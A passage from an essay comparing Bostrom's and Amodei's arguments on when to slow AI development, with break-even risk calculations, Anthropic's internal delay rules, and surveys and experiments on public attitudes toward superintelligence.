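Amodei and Bostrom both think that delay is most useful when researchers have informative systems to study, but they disagree about when that is. Bostrom would usually hurry until human-level AI exists and then pause before full deployment. Amodei would slow down earlier, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, when Bostrom's slogan calls for speed. But if researchers are already learning as much from current models as Amodei says, the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects later may have begun.

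Bostrom's basic formula gives a rough test. Suppose a slowdown postpones the launch by two years, and count only people now alive. The slowdown is worthwhile if it brings the risk below the following levels, which depend on whether people die at the 2.5 percent a year Bostrom assumes or at today's rate of just under 0.8 percent:

| Risk without the slowdown | Bostrom's death rate | Today's death rate |
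|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 16% | 19% |
| 50% | 48% | 49% |

If two more years would "greatly reduce" the risk, say by half, the slowdown passes easily when the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent. At 5 percent, halving the risk is enough only with today's death rate. Amodei gives no starting figure, so it's unclear which row he has in mind.

The result also depends on how fast safety work advances before human-level AI arrives. In Bostrom's scenario, safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year, so two years of it would lower a 20 percent risk to about 18 percent. That would justify the delay at today's death rate but not at the death rate in his model, where safety work would have to reduce the risk by about 10 percent a year. Someone who accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning could therefore support Amodei's slowdown after changing one doubtful assumption.

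The two proposals also restrict different activities. For 14 days, Anthropic's rule bars the company from using a new model to make its successors more capable, but not from selling it. Bostrom's pause delays full deployment. If the greatest danger is that AI will improve itself inside a laboratory, the date of public release may matter much less than the date research with the new model begins. An analysis that assumes a single launch cannot represent both dates.

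Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest to the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive, in which a leading company uses up part of its lead. But he had in mind a company already able to build human-level AI, and Anthropic delayed before reaching that point. He also points out that measures adopted for other reasons, such as taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports or laws that make it harder to dismiss workers, would slow AI too. A government that wants to know how its policies affect the pace of AI has to count these as well.

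Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if it results from practical expert judgement. Häggström and the signatories of the October statement want the public to have a decisive say. These concerns conflict, since an expert committee that could end a pause whenever it judged the time right could also launch superintelligence when most people opposed it.

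### What the public wants

In his reply to Bostrom, Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Surveys are a crude measure of the public's preferences, but they suggest that people see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity. In a Pew Research Center report from September 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Pew had reported that April that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

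Around the time of its October statement, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults specifically about superintelligence. It reported that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and the 64 percent combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. These surveys came before the incidents of 2026. People who say AI should be "proven safe" have not said how many years of medical progress they would give up for the proof, and More and his opponents disagree about that trade-off.

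In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

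This is evidence against one version of the complaint about existential-risk thinking, that fear of extinction distracts the public from problems AI is causing now. More's version is about hope, and testing it would require asking people how much they would spend on ageing research after they had read about extinction. Worry alone also doesn't imply support for regulation. A person who becomes more afraid of superintelligence might want a ban, but might also conclude, as Vance and Trump did about the race with China, that their own country should build it first.
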